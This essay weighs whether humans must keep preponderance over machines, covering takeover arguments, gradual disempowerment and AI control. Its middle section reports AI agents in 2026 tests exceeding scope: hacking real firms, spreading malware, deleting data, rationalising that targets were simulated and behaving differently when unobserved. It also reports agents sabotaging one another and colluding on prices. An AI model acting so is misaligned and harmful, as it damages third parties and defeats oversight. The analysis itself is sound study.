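# Must Humans Keep the Upper Hand over Machines in Decisions, Law Enforcement, Force and Resources?

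## What does it mean for humans to stay dominant over machines?

Machines now do part of the work of governing, policing, fighting and investing, and people disagree about how much of it they should be allowed to do. The debate draws on political philosophy, military law and research on artificial intelligence (AI), which is software that performs tasks that otherwise take human thought. One position is that people should stay dominant. In its strongest form, it holds that people may hand machines as many tasks as they like but must keep preponderance in four domains: decision-making, enforcement of rules, use of force and control of resources. Preponderance means holding most of the power in a domain, though not necessarily all of it, and enough to decide the outcome when people and machines conflict.

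Humans can stay dominant over machines and still delegate a lot to them. Delegation means giving a machine a task or a decision while a person or institution keeps the right to take it back. A bank can let software approve loans, and a navy can let software steer its ships. The claim that humans must stay dominant rules out only arrangements in which nobody could, in practice, overrule the machine or take the job away from it.

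The four-part list is one way of dividing the question, which is at least a generation old. Around 1999 the British academic Perri 6 wrote a study called "Morals for Robots and Cyborgs" for the computer company Bull. According to The Irish Times' *Study offers glimpse of robotic future*, it set out 15 principles of "techno-ethics" and discussed, among other things, the conduct of war by machines and their effect on jobs. In *Ethics, Regulation and the New Artificial Intelligence, Part I* (2001), Perri 6 treated the question of which decisions people should delegate to machines as a key concern. Conn (2017), in *When Should Machines Make Decisions?*, asked researchers about a later version, one of the 23 Asilomar AI Principles: "Humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems." The preponderance claim asks for more than that. If people freely chose to delegate everything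 permanently, they would satisfy the Asilomar wording but lose preponderance.

### Why these four domains

Decisions set the aims, and enforcement makes them binding. Force settles the disputes that ordinary enforcement can't, and resources (money, energy, land, computing power) sustain the other three. Because each depends on the others, a group that loses one will find the other three harder to keep. A parliament could still pass every law in a country where machines run the tax office, the police and the army and no human remembers how to do those jobs, but its votes would take effect only as far as the machines carried them out.

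Some of these links are already familiar from politics without machines. *Extreme power concentration*, a map of research directions on the forum LessWrong, points out that anyone who wants to get things done by force in a modern state tends to need many soldiers to comply. Drone armies would move that power from the soldiers to whoever controls the drones, so a change in the use of force would remove a check on decision-making. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* starts from resources and argues that AI systems that displace workers could leave the vast majority of people with much less economic power, and therefore less political power. Both arguments concern where automation could lead, and the second depends on systems far more capable than today's taking over most work.

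Persuasion has no separate place among the four domains. The LessWrong map treats ideological power as separate from military and economic power, and cites a UK government study in which AI models persuaded people better than expert canvassers did in ordinary chats. People could control all four domains and still use them for ends that a machine had persuaded them to want. Persuasion fits best under decision-making, as influence on the people who decide, which is a good reason to consider what shaped a decision as well as who signed it.

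### Monopoly, veto and approval

Hardly anyone asks for humans to make every decision. Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist whom Conn interviewed, gave the example of a robot that walks on legs. The person in charge is content to let the robot choose where each foot lands, as long as that doesn't conflict with a higher-level command. The robot makes nearly all the decisions by number, so the "larger share" of power has to mean making the weightier decisions and being able to prevail in a conflict, rather than making more decisions.

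Greene also saw that the example doesn't cover every case. Footsteps are easy to delegate because the limits are easy to state. But he asked of a machine that behaves in flexible, open-ended ways, "how do you delegate anything without delegating everything?" An employer who tells an employee to solve a problem doesn't add that the employee mustn't murder anybody or spend all the company's money on it, because the employer relies on background assumptions that a machine may not share.

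A veto is weaker than preponderance because its holder can only block what someone else proposes. A city council that can reject a machine's budget, but has no staff left who could draft another, will probably give in well before the city runs out of money. Vetoes also tend to come late. In Breaking Defense's *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI* (2018), Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, warned that by the time a decision reaches the human operator, it is probably too late. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) raises a related concern that machines displace human judgment in the earlier steps of the kill chain, the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. One such step is data fusion, which merges many sensor feeds into one picture. An officer with a veto over the strike is then judging a scene that software has already interpreted.

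Preponderance doesn't require people to approve every act a machine takes. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) distinguishes between making moral decisions and carrying them out. It uses the example of a guided torpedo, which only carries out a moral decision that people made when it left the ship. The paper rules out any autonomous behaviour by the machine that influences the outcome of the moral decision. Read literally, that would forbid even software that ranks targets for an officer, because the ranking influences the choice. Preponderance is a looser standard that lets machines influence the result as long as people hold the deciding share.

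Approving every act is not enough either. The US government has argued, in a passage quoted in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020), that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve recommended strikes exercises little or no judgment over the use of force. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) proposes to scale approval to risk. For content moderation, a machine may propose decisions under compulsory human supervision, while for surgical robots and autonomous weapons, it may only support a person who makes the final choice. People would set the goals throughout and keep final authority over crucial choices, which comes fairly close to preponderance. It is harder to say what such authority would need to be real, and so to count as meaningful human control.

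### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases from the literature on weapons describe where a person stands in an automated process, but they are easier to illustrate with traffic fines. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) observed in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* that machines can now handle the whole enforcement process for some offences, from detecting the offence and identifying the offender to imposing the punishment.

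Suppose a camera records a speeding car. If an officer has to look at the picture and approve the fine before it goes out, a human is in the loop. If the system sends out fines by itself while an officer watches and can stop any of them, the human is on the loop. If the system detects the car, reads the plate and charges the owner without anyone's involvement once it is running, the human is out of the loop.

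People often mistake these phrases for a scale of human power, from most to least. The camera example shows why they aren't one.

An officer who approves hundreds of fines a shift is in the loop but may have only nominal control, with the machine's output settling the result. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook signs that it is wrong, makes this more likely. The officer on the loop has a similar problem. John Havens, who led an ethics initiative at the engineering body IEEE, told Conn that the most dangerous arrangement is one where people hear that the system works 99% of the time and they can just sit there. They stop paying attention and then struggle to refocus when something goes wrong.

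A town whose speed cameras operate with nobody in the loop still has preponderance over its traffic enforcement if the council sets the speed limit, drivers can appeal to a magistrate, and the council could switch off the cameras and send officers back out next week. The town has revocability, which is the practical ability to take a delegated role back from a machine without more expense or disruption than people can bear.

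### Legal authority and practical influence

The officer with hundreds of fines to approve has legal authority, meaning that courts and other officials recognise the officer's right to decide. But the officer may have very little practical influence, which is how far a person's judgment changes what happens.

*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) describes how legal authority can separate from the practical ability to use it. The paper is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide variety of domains. Such a system could wield power by making decisions itself, or by carrying out human decisions in a way that makes the decision maker reliant on it. In a company, it might act as the chief executive, or it might do the many low-level tasks that keep the business going. In the second case, the directors keep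 their legal authority. But as reliance grows, Sotala and Yampolskiy argue, replacing the systems becomes ever more difficult. If the firm can't run for a day without its software, the board can't use its right to remove that software.

The claim about dominance therefore has to be about practical influence, with law as one means of securing it. Law also matters because it settles who answers for harm. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* reports wide agreement that humans should stay in the kill chain and much less agreement on why. Some people want a human in control so that a human can be held responsible for bad outcomes. Others think only humans can apply rules such as international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, because its drafters wrote it for humans to carry out. Applying the law takes actual judgment, but a signature from someone with legal authority might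 be enough if the only aim is to have someone to hold responsible. Even then, it seems unfair to blame a person who couldn't have changed the result.

### Which humans?

"Humans" could mean humanity at large or a few people with very capable machines. The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, defines disenfranchisement as humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. He counts both democratic consultation and the whims of a single dictator as human influence, so a world in which one person commands every machine would not meet his definition of disenfranchisement.

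It would fail others. Bales distinguishes disenfranchisement from incapacitation and domination. Incapacitation is the loss of people's capacity to build flourishing lives. Domination, in republican political theory, means being subject to another's unchecked power, even when the holder uses it kindly. Bales is concerned with AI systems that seize power, but a human owner of such systems could inflict both incapacitation and domination on everyone else.

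Power is unequal today but still fairly spread out. 80,000 Hours notes that over two billion people live in electoral democracies, that no country earns more than a quarter of world output and that no company earns as much as 1%. Advanced AI could change this. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has described AGI as "a country of geniuses in a data center". *All Watched Over* (2026) asks whether the company that owns the data center or the AI itself rules that country.

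Neither answer would leave humanity at large in charge. The demand for human dominance is therefore ambiguous, and this matters for policy because a measure that keeps machines obedient to their owner can also strengthen the owner against everybody else. The strong form of the claim requires many people to share control and be able to use it to check one another. They may not agree on whom to trust with it. The Irish Times reported that in a survey of 1,001 people in the UK that accompanied Perri 6's study, 48% said they would trust the government least to monitor technological advances, while only 14% would trust the computer industry to do it.

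### The question in December 2026, and three replies

AI systems, some in regular use and some prototypes, already drive cars, trade shares and operate military drones. The most capable ones work as agents, programs that pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision. In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing opened an unexpected line of communication, got onto the internet and broke into another firm's servers. The intrusion lasted days. Who could overrule such systems, and how fast, is therefore a practical question.

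One reply to the demand for preponderance is that it comes too late. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI researcher at the University of Louisville, told Conn that "in many ways we have already surrendered control to machines". By his figures, AIs made over 85% of all stock trades in 2017. He also cited power plants, electric grids and traffic lights. He argued that people are too slow to respond to ultrafast events and can't keep thousands of variables in mind. But a firm can leave every trade to software while its managers choose the aims and the limits on risk. Yampolskiy also said that people would want to intervene where a machine's decisions diverge from their own, and preponderance is about those cases. His point about speed is harder to answer, since a right to intervene is of little use during a crash that lasts seconds.

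Others think machines would use the power better. *Machine Ruling* (2015) describes them as fair, reliable, honest and free of the emotions that sway human rulers. It says they could serve very many people at once and pass on their knowledge indefinitely, and it predicts an end to man-made discrimination and abuse of power. Much of this assumes that the machines work as their designers intended and that the designers had good intentions. Even if a machine usually decided better than any official, the question of who could correct its mistakes would remain.

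The remaining reply is that human control may be worth having but is probably too great a disadvantage for anyone to keep. *All Watched Over* warns that if AIs become more intelligent than people, the temptation to give them more control for economic or military advantage may be hard to resist. It says concentrated power could be the "default path", but insists that this is not inevitable. Sotala and Yampolskiy write that once a machine does a task about as well as a person and costs less, employers have a strong incentive to switch. The work left for people requires adaptability, which increases the reward for building adaptable machines. On this view, a firm or an army that keeps people in charge at every step would lose ground to rivals that don't, however good its reasons.

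## Is greater intelligence enough for machines to take power?

People sometimes assume that machines will end up in charge if they become more intelligent than humans. Kevin Warwick, then professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, argued this in his 1997 book *March of the Machines*. *Come in humans, your time is up* (Warwick, 1997) summarizes the argument. It reasons that humans must dominate other animals because of their intelligence, since many animals are stronger or faster. It concludes that because machines will become more intelligent than humans, they will come to dominate humans, who must be ready for "a life of slavery".

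Warwick expected machines to overtake humans because they differ from humans. A network, for instance, can spread its decision-making over a wide area. He didn't claim that machines would be conscious or think as people do.

The argument moves rather quickly from explaining why humans dominate animals to predicting what would happen between humans and something they had built. One of Warwick's own examples shows that greater intelligence may not be enough. He wrote that if a superhuman with 1,000 times normal brain power were born, people could probably sink it in the Thames one night and sleep soundly afterwards. He wanted to show how safe humans are from biological rivals, but the superhuman loses despite being far more intelligent than its killers, presumably because it is alone and they control everything around it.

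Warwick later told Christopher, in the interview *Kevin Warwick*, that humans owe their position to intelligence "coupled with the power to do something about it", and that something more intelligent and more powerful would most likely be in control. This version is harder to deny, mostly because it assumes that the machines are already more powerful, but it leaves open how they would become so.

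Warwick argued in 1997 that people would hand power to machines. An intelligent network with no way to act on the physical world would be "limited" to taking over banking, running the stock exchange and arranging trade, though that already seems like a lot of power. If a country gave such a network missiles and pilotless planes so that it could respond to attacks automatically, it might fire first, especially if the enemy had an intelligent system too. Switching it off would leave the country very vulnerable. Warwick thought the internet was already too big, and people too dependent on it, for anyone to switch it off.

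This argument is separate from the one about animals, and better. It concerns whether people can take back control they have given to machines, and it works even if the machines are less intelligent than people, since a country can come to depend on quite a stupid system.

### The most intelligent people don't rule

In *The supposed inevitability of robot domination*, Blay Whitby and Kane Oliver (2000) replied to Warwick and two other writers who had made similar predictions. They accepted that a takeover was possible but denied that it was inevitable or even probable. They called it "clearly false" that intelligence is enough to gain power. Neither the most intelligent nor the most knowledgeable people rule human societies, and they never have. Other factors matter at least as much. Whitby and Oliver suspected that academics overrate intelligence because it is what they themselves have.

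This refutes the claim that more intelligence always brings more power, but it is weaker evidence about very large gaps in intelligence. The gap between a prime minister and a physics professor is tiny compared with the one Warwick had in mind, and no human group has ever lived alongside another that was as far ahead of it as people are of cattle. History does show, though, that people usually gain power through offices, allies and other people's loyalty, so anyone who predicts a takeover should explain how machines would get these things or do without them.

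### Perri 6 on what else power takes

Perri 6's *Ethics, Regulation and the New Artificial Intelligence, Part I* gives a fuller account of what machines would need in order to take power. It makes four objections to the idea that more capable machines would do so.

One objection is that better calculation doesn't remove value judgments from decisions. Even if a machine could forecast exactly how many lives a new hospital would save and how many jobs a new railway would create, somebody would still have to decide how to weigh jobs against lives. This is a good argument against the idea that machines should rule because they would know best, but it doesn't show that they couldn't rule. A machine could weigh jobs against lives using whatever values its training had given it, good or bad.

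Some recent evidence suggests that machines do much better at tasks that don't require value judgments. For Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers had groups of AI agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. The games were bad under every set of instructions, with baffling interfaces and a pace that didn't suit human players. The researchers concluded that the models had poor taste in this area and needed a lot of human direction. Taste in games is different from ethical judgment, though, and newer models may do better.

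Perri 6 also denied that people and machines must compete for the same roles. If machines calculate loads and engineers decide what to build, neither has to displace the other. That was a fair description of 2001, but the boundary has since moved. In September 2026 Anthropic published a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, written in code so that a computer can check every step. A researcher directed the dozens of agents that wrote it. Two months later the company reported a second run in which an agent led the team and no researcher steered it. People still chose the goal, but nothing in the technology reserves that role for them, so they will keep it only if they decide to.

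### Can machines act together?

Perri 6's third objection is that taking power requires collective action, which purely rational agents find hard. Many must take part, but each does better by letting the rest run the risk, so a perfectly rational agent would not join. People overcome this through loyalty, shame, promises and punishment, none of which comes from being better at calculation. Better calculation might even make cooperation harder, because each machine would see more clearly what it could gain by holding back.

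The second Fermat run is a good test of whether machines can work together at all. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reports that Anthropic set up a team of one lead agent and 999 helpers, which used a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work. The first run had taken 11 days and relied on a platform designed for such projects, which Anthropic adopted after early attempts failed because agents lost track of the state of the work. The second run took 28.7 hours without the platform and produced a proof one-seventh as long.

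But the agents had a lot of help from people. Anthropic gave them 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 smaller results from the first run. It also imposed the hierarchy and kept every agent off the internet.

Axiom Math took on a larger proof, the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of mathematical symmetry. About a hundred mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills some 15,000 pages. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days, and the project produced about 43.1 million lines of code. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues credit 31 people in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* and publish the initial blueprint the team gave the agents.

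So humans directed both teams, closely in Axiom's case and through the set-up in Anthropic's second run. The teams also had an easier problem than the one Perri 6 described. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report* distinguishes miscoordination, where agents with a shared goal fail to cooperate, from conflict, where agents' goals differ. Perri 6's objection is mainly about conflict, but the agents in the proof teams had to avoid miscoordination, since they shared a goal and had nothing to gain by leaving the work to others.

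This isn't enough to sustain the objection. A developer can run a thousand copies of one model on the same instruction, whereas a general can't give a whole army the same desires. If those copies attempted a takeover, they might not face the collective action problem that deters a rational person from joining a revolution.

Where agents do have different goals, the results are mixed. In one of Anthropic's multi-agent experiments, three copies of a model, at first unaware of one another, each had to rewrite the same program in a different language. They soon began to sabotage one another's work. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled. With the more capable Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, though in some of those runs one agent had first stopped the conflict by force. In another experiment, agents competing for a system with limited capacity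 flooded it with requests, and in one run the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million jobs. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) found that groups did worse in all four simulated settings when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody.

But selfish agents sometimes cooperated very well. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a simulated market, where each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they had no direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list. A cartel is a standard example of the collective action problem, because every member can gain by undercutting the others, and these agents solved it without help.

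Agents can also pool their abilities in an attack. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, which draws partly on a talk by OpenAI, describes agents that used methods other agents had shared on a message board. Sharing these methods may have helped the agents succeed where they would otherwise have failed. Machines still cooperate unreliably, but it would be unwise to assume that they will fail to cooperate.

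### Judgment and institutions

Finally, Perri 6 objects that power requires judgment under uncertainty, and that such judgment rests on institutions, which intelligence alone doesn't provide. When the facts don't settle a question, a minister can rely on precedent and on advisers with reputations to protect, and can expect courts and newspapers to catch some of the mistakes.

Anthropic's experiments lend this some support. The researchers divided facts among four agents. The facts that all four held pointed to the wrong choice, but the facts each held privately, taken together, pointed to the right one. A single agent with all the facts nearly always chose correctly. Groups of Mythos 5 agents did so about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models only 17% to 36%. Most of the failure therefore came from how the agents shared and weighed what they knew. Still, the stronger model did much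 better in the same arrangement, which supports Warwick's view. The researchers add that agents today have "no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to".

Machines may not need institutions of their own, though. A program that works inside a bank or a ministry can use that organisation's money, legal powers and reputation. If so, Perri 6's objection is a reason to doubt that machines will seize power from outside, but it hardly applies to machines gaining influence inside organisations that people already trust.

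Whitby and Oliver credited Perri 6 with a related point, that real-world knowledge would be extremely expensive for machines to acquire. This argument is now much weaker, because developers pay that expense when they train a model and can then run as many copies as they have computers for. Anthropic now describes agents as having broader knowledge than any person.

### Do machines need a motive?

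Whitby and Oliver thought that almost everyone who wrote about a machine takeover had forgotten to ask why machines would want one. Writers assumed that machines able to dominate people would be motivated to do it, perhaps because they were projecting human motives onto them. Gaining power over humans would take great effort, and a machine would need a reason to make it. Malevolent people might program the motive in, but Whitby and Oliver regarded human malevolence as a familiar problem, quite distinct from a robot takeover.

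After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs. In July it announced that three of its models had compromised the systems of three organisations, as Axios reported in *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). In September Anthropic added a fourth incident and published a longer study, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

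All four happened during cybersecurity exercises in which a model had to retrieve a secret piece of data from a target in a fictional scenario. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up meant that it did. The instructions also didn't say which systems were in bounds. The models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released versions, which is standard for such tests. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

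Mythos 5 did the most worrying things. It published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, then got into a real security company's database. It wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it wasn't. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but treated it as part of the exercise, partly because the company had the same name as the fictional target. It downloaded user data and deleted records. An unreleased research model broke into outside accounts and stopped when it worked out that they were real. Stopping may have been luck, since the model usually carried on when researchers reran it from earlier points. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task.

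Anthropic had said in July that these incidents looked more like operational failures, with models attacking real targets because they mistook them for simulated ones. In September it withdrew that account and, in a new study, blamed biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence to justify carrying on, and recklessness, a willingness to cause harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. When researchers edited the record to give Mythos 5 clearer evidence that its surroundings were real, its behaviour hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. But Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempts to evade oversight.

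Those last findings come from the company that built the models, although it revised its account in a way that was less favorable to its own product. METR, an outside evaluator, has agreed to investigate independently. Mythos 5 was also more likely to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers, which is in slight tension with the reassuring part of the conclusion.

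The faulty set-up can't be the whole explanation either. In a separate exercise, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and that its actions affected real people and organisations.

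Nothing in these cases looks like a wish to dominate anybody, so Whitby and Oliver were right about that motive. But they were wrong to draw so much comfort from its absence, because an ordinary task was enough to motivate quite a lot of harm. Mythos 5 needed a phone number to make progress on its exercise, so it looked for money to pay for one. A machine that seeks money or access for some other goal can end up competing with people for them, even if it has no interest in power.

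This is still far from ruling a country. All the models were trying to finish an exercise, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. In a simulated copy of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

### Takeover as a crime to prevent

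Later in the same paper, in the section *How To Avoid A Robot Takeover*, Whitby and Oliver suggested treating the problem as "theoretical crime prevention". A crime requires a motive, the means and an opportunity, so people should avoid giving machines all three. The paper recommends failsafe mechanisms, "buddy systems", ethical programming and, perhaps most importantly, "humans as final arbiters in decision making".

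The scheme fits the 2026 incidents surprisingly well. The exercise supplied a motive, the model's skill without the usual safeguards supplied the means, and the open connection supplied the opportunity. Opportunity was probably the easiest to remove, and Anthropic believes the four incidents wouldn't have happened if the test environments had been properly cut off. The final arbiter was missing, since the models alternated between reasoning and acting with no human turn in between.

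Having a person approve the final step isn't always practical. Nobody could have approved every command from 1,000 agents in the Fermat run, so Anthropic used software to check each command before it ran and a second monitor to review the team's actions. Automated checks can also fail. In Anthropic's tests, new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led them to classify the target as simulated. The company's new live monitors reliably caught such behaviour.

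Whitby and Oliver didn't expect safeguards to be infallible, so they also worried that a takeover would be much more likely once intelligent machines were everywhere. They thought machines could spread by taking over existing structures. They wanted close scrutiny of any government order requiring all citizens to have a particular relationship with technology. They also suggested, a bit mischievously, that a chip implant like Warwick's was one of the best ways to make sure that technology is always with you. Intelligent machines are now becoming ubiquitous at work. Paliskara and colleagues cite a projection that one coding agent, Claude Code, would write at least 20% of each day's new code contributions by the end of 2026.

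### Which objections still stand?

The main objection to Warwick, that intelligence isn't the same as power, has held up. To take power, a machine also needs access, resources, and either the cooperation of others or a way to do without it. Perri 6's point about value judgments also holds, and is a reason not to treat a machine's greater ability as a right to rule.

The objections meant to show that we are safe are weaker. Machines with a shared goal can work together in large numbers, and the roles that people keep for themselves depend on human choices. Machines' lack of a motive to dominate reduces only the risk that they will set out to do so. Institutions are still an obstacle to machines that act alone, but companies and governments remove that obstacle whenever they give a machine a post inside an organisation.

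Whitby and Oliver expected people to make the right choices, partly because they thought that most of those in power had "the right stuff". Most of their conclusion depends on this argument, which is their weakest. Warwick's better argument was that people would give machines important jobs and then be unable to take those jobs back. This could happen without any machine seizing power, and none of the early objections addresses it.

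## How could people lose control without any machine seizing it?

Warwick's worry about dependence on machines has since grown into a more careful argument. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*, which Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart wrote in 2024, sets it out in five steps. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects.)

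1. AI systems will become much better than people at making decisions.
2. People will therefore give them most decisions, at least where competence matters.
3. AI systems will also be able to take over decisions that nobody meant to give them, because they will be good at manipulating situations.
4. Once AI systems make most decisions, people no longer control the future.
5. A future that people don't control will be bad by human standards.

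People could lose control even if machines don't make better decisions or manipulate anyone. AI Impacts notes that machines might be chosen because they are cheaper or faster instead. And if people freely give away most decisions, they have little control left for a machine to take.

The argument is weak where it moves from machines making most decisions to machines controlling the future. AI Impacts itself gives the main counterargument, that people don't generally seem to lose power by owning software that is far better than they are at something. A machine can make most of the decisions without making the most important ones, as with Greene's walking robot.

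Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher whom AI Impacts quotes, describes a case with a different outcome. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. He has no adult allies, and he can't tell from interviews or references which applicants have his interests at heart. An experienced owner could hire the same manager and stay in control. The child may lose control because he can't judge the manager's work or do without it. So the argument from inferiority needs another premise, that people will become unable to judge or replace the machines they rely on. The argument also doesn't explain why whole societies would let that happen.

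### The six claims of gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, tried to explain it. Their paper first appeared in January 2025 under the title "Gradual Disempowerment", which has become the usual name for a step-by-step loss of human influence with no sudden seizure of power. It makes six claims:

1. People live within large systems, such as governments and markets, that are fairly well aligned with them, meaning that the systems broadly produce what people want. Nothing guarantees that this will last.
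2. Two things keep the systems aligned. People steer them on purpose, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy, and the systems need human labour and thought in order to run.
3. If the systems come to need people less, both kinds of control weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI may chase those rewards more effectively than people did.
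5. The systems depend on one another, so a failure in one can make failures in the others worse.
6. If they all drift together, people will probably end up unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable even to keep themselves alive.

The argument depends mostly on the difference between explicit control, which people exercise on purpose, and implicit control, which they have because society can't run without them. For example, citizens have explicit control over a tax office of a thousand clerks through elections. But if a minister wanted the office to ruin his opponents with false tax bills, clerks would have to write the bills, and some would refuse or call a newspaper. The government also has to keep the clerks healthy, literate and willing to turn up. Its need for them limits what it can do, even though they aren't trying to control it.

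If software that follows instructions replaces the clerks, those limits disappear, even though every citizen has as many votes as before. Kulveit and colleagues think people underrate implicit control because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

Explicit control also depends on the implicit kind. Most people buy things with wages, and a government that ignored an election result would today have to worry about strikes, unpaid taxes and police who don't obey. In an interview that 80,000 Hours released in January 2026, David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, told Rob Wiblin that "life can only get so bad when you're needed". He argued that liberal democracy spread because countries with educated, free citizens built better armies and economies. This is one of several explanations of democracy. The paper's thesis can hold even if this explanation is only partly right, because the thesis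 requires only that being needed helps people to be heard.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine similarly argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that citizens gain bargaining power through their votes and economic output, which gives governments a reason to provide schools, courts and free speech. If AI replaces people's work, powerful actors could lose the incentive to invest in people.

### How the loss spreads

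A company that no longer needs many workers can spend more on lobbying, and the laws it obtains can make it richer. Culture also shapes what people ask of companies and governments. *Memetic Capture* (2026) treats culture as the start of a cycle. It argues that people form their values through culture, so a culture that has drifted away from human interests leads to bad politics, and then to weak regulation of the economy. This speeds up the adoption of AI, which then produces even more of the culture.

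*Memetic Capture* adds that this is already happening, and that recommendation algorithms on social media have radicalised politics and shifted elections. The only work it cites there is from 2014, which is weak support for such a large claim.

The links between the economy, culture and the state could also keep all three healthy. Well-off voters can demand laws that protect their income, and a lively press can help them do it. Feedback amplifies whatever change comes first, good or bad, so the links alone don't show that people will lose control. The argument also relies on AI replacing people in all three over roughly the same period, which would make it hard for changes in one to correct problems in the others.

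### A state that lives on AI profits

Suppose a country gets most of its tax revenue from workers. Its firms gradually replace them with AI, wages shrink, and the government turns to the companies that own the AI for revenue.

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) estimates that the companies that own the AI would receive about an eighth of national output if their markup stays fixed. Their share rises to about a quarter if they can charge more as automation deepens, and approaches half if the AI-run part of the economy also grows. These figures depend on assumptions about pricing, and the simulation leaves out competition between AI-run firms and human-run ones. But at any of these shares, a treasury could come to depend on a handful of taxpayers.

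The ministers' incentives have changed. The treasury used to lose tax revenue when people were unhealthy or badly educated, but now it mostly doesn't. A march that stops the capital costs less in lost output than it used to. A company that pays a tenth of all tax can ask for a lower rate and hint that it might move its data centers abroad.

Then the government proposes to freeze the basic income on which most people live. They can vote against it, but they have no jobs from which to strike, and the opposition party would face the same treasury and the same companies. If the freeze goes through, people will have less money for campaigns and lawyers and be less able to resist the next cut, even though no machine has disobeyed anyone.

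Duvenaud thinks that politics would also turn nastier. When people create their own wealth, one person's success doesn't take much from anybody else. If everyone lives on a fixed pot of public money, each group has a reason to argue that another deserves less. He also expects that millions of people with free time would protest so effectively that governments would restrict protest. Wiblin saw a tension in people losing their power because they are too good at using it, and Duvenaud accepted that description. He also conceded that people might join together and get a larger pot.

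The nearest real comparison is with countries that live on oil. A different paper also called *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on tokens (the units of text that AI models process), says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because their governments have no incentive to look after them. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which have spent oil money on public jobs, schools and health care for decades. But neither lets its citizens choose the government. The comparison is therefore better evidence that people could lose their political voice than that they could lose their income, and it suggests that people can live comfortably without a voice for generations.

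Norway has remained a democracy despite its enormous oil wealth, but it was a democracy before it found the oil, and most of its adults work and pay tax. It therefore doesn't show what happens when a state can do without its people's labour.

Pensioners are a better counterexample. Most of them don't work, yet politicians in many democracies are afraid to cut their benefits. Evidently a group can protect itself with votes alone, even when the economy doesn't depend on its work. But this is only limited reassurance, because pensioners live among workers who love them and expect to become pensioners themselves. If nobody worked, people would not have those allies.

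### Would the owners keep their power?

Tom Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, argues that the economic part of the thesis doesn't work as stated. People would stop earning wages but would still own the capital. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to human owners, and very capable AI can invest it for them. If AI systems do earn wages, governments can tax those at more than 50% and pass the money on. Davidson accepts that only a small fraction of people own much capital, so he expects a few people to become extremely powerful. He guesses that everybody losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either this concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

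Duvenaud answers that owners have lost out before. The English aristocracy owned the land, had political connections and could see the Industrial Revolution happening, yet mostly missed the new wealth. Kings once held absolute power and ended up as figureheads. But he called this one of the fuzzier parts of the story, and said he had no "slam-dunk" account of why people wouldn't keep a small share of the wealth forever.

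The example of the kings only partly supports the argument that people could lose control without anyone seizing it. Parliament fought Charles I and executed him in 1649, and James II lost his throne to an invading army in 1688. What happened later fits the argument better. No British monarch has refused to approve a law since 1708, although the legal right to refuse still exists. Formal power can therefore become nominal and stay that way for centuries, though it may first have to be weakened by violence.

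Ownership also depends on the state enforcing it. A worker who loses her savings can go back to work, but someone who lives entirely on shares has no other income if a government cancels them or a court declines to protect them. Living on income from capital would therefore make people more dependent on the state, at a time when it had less need of them.

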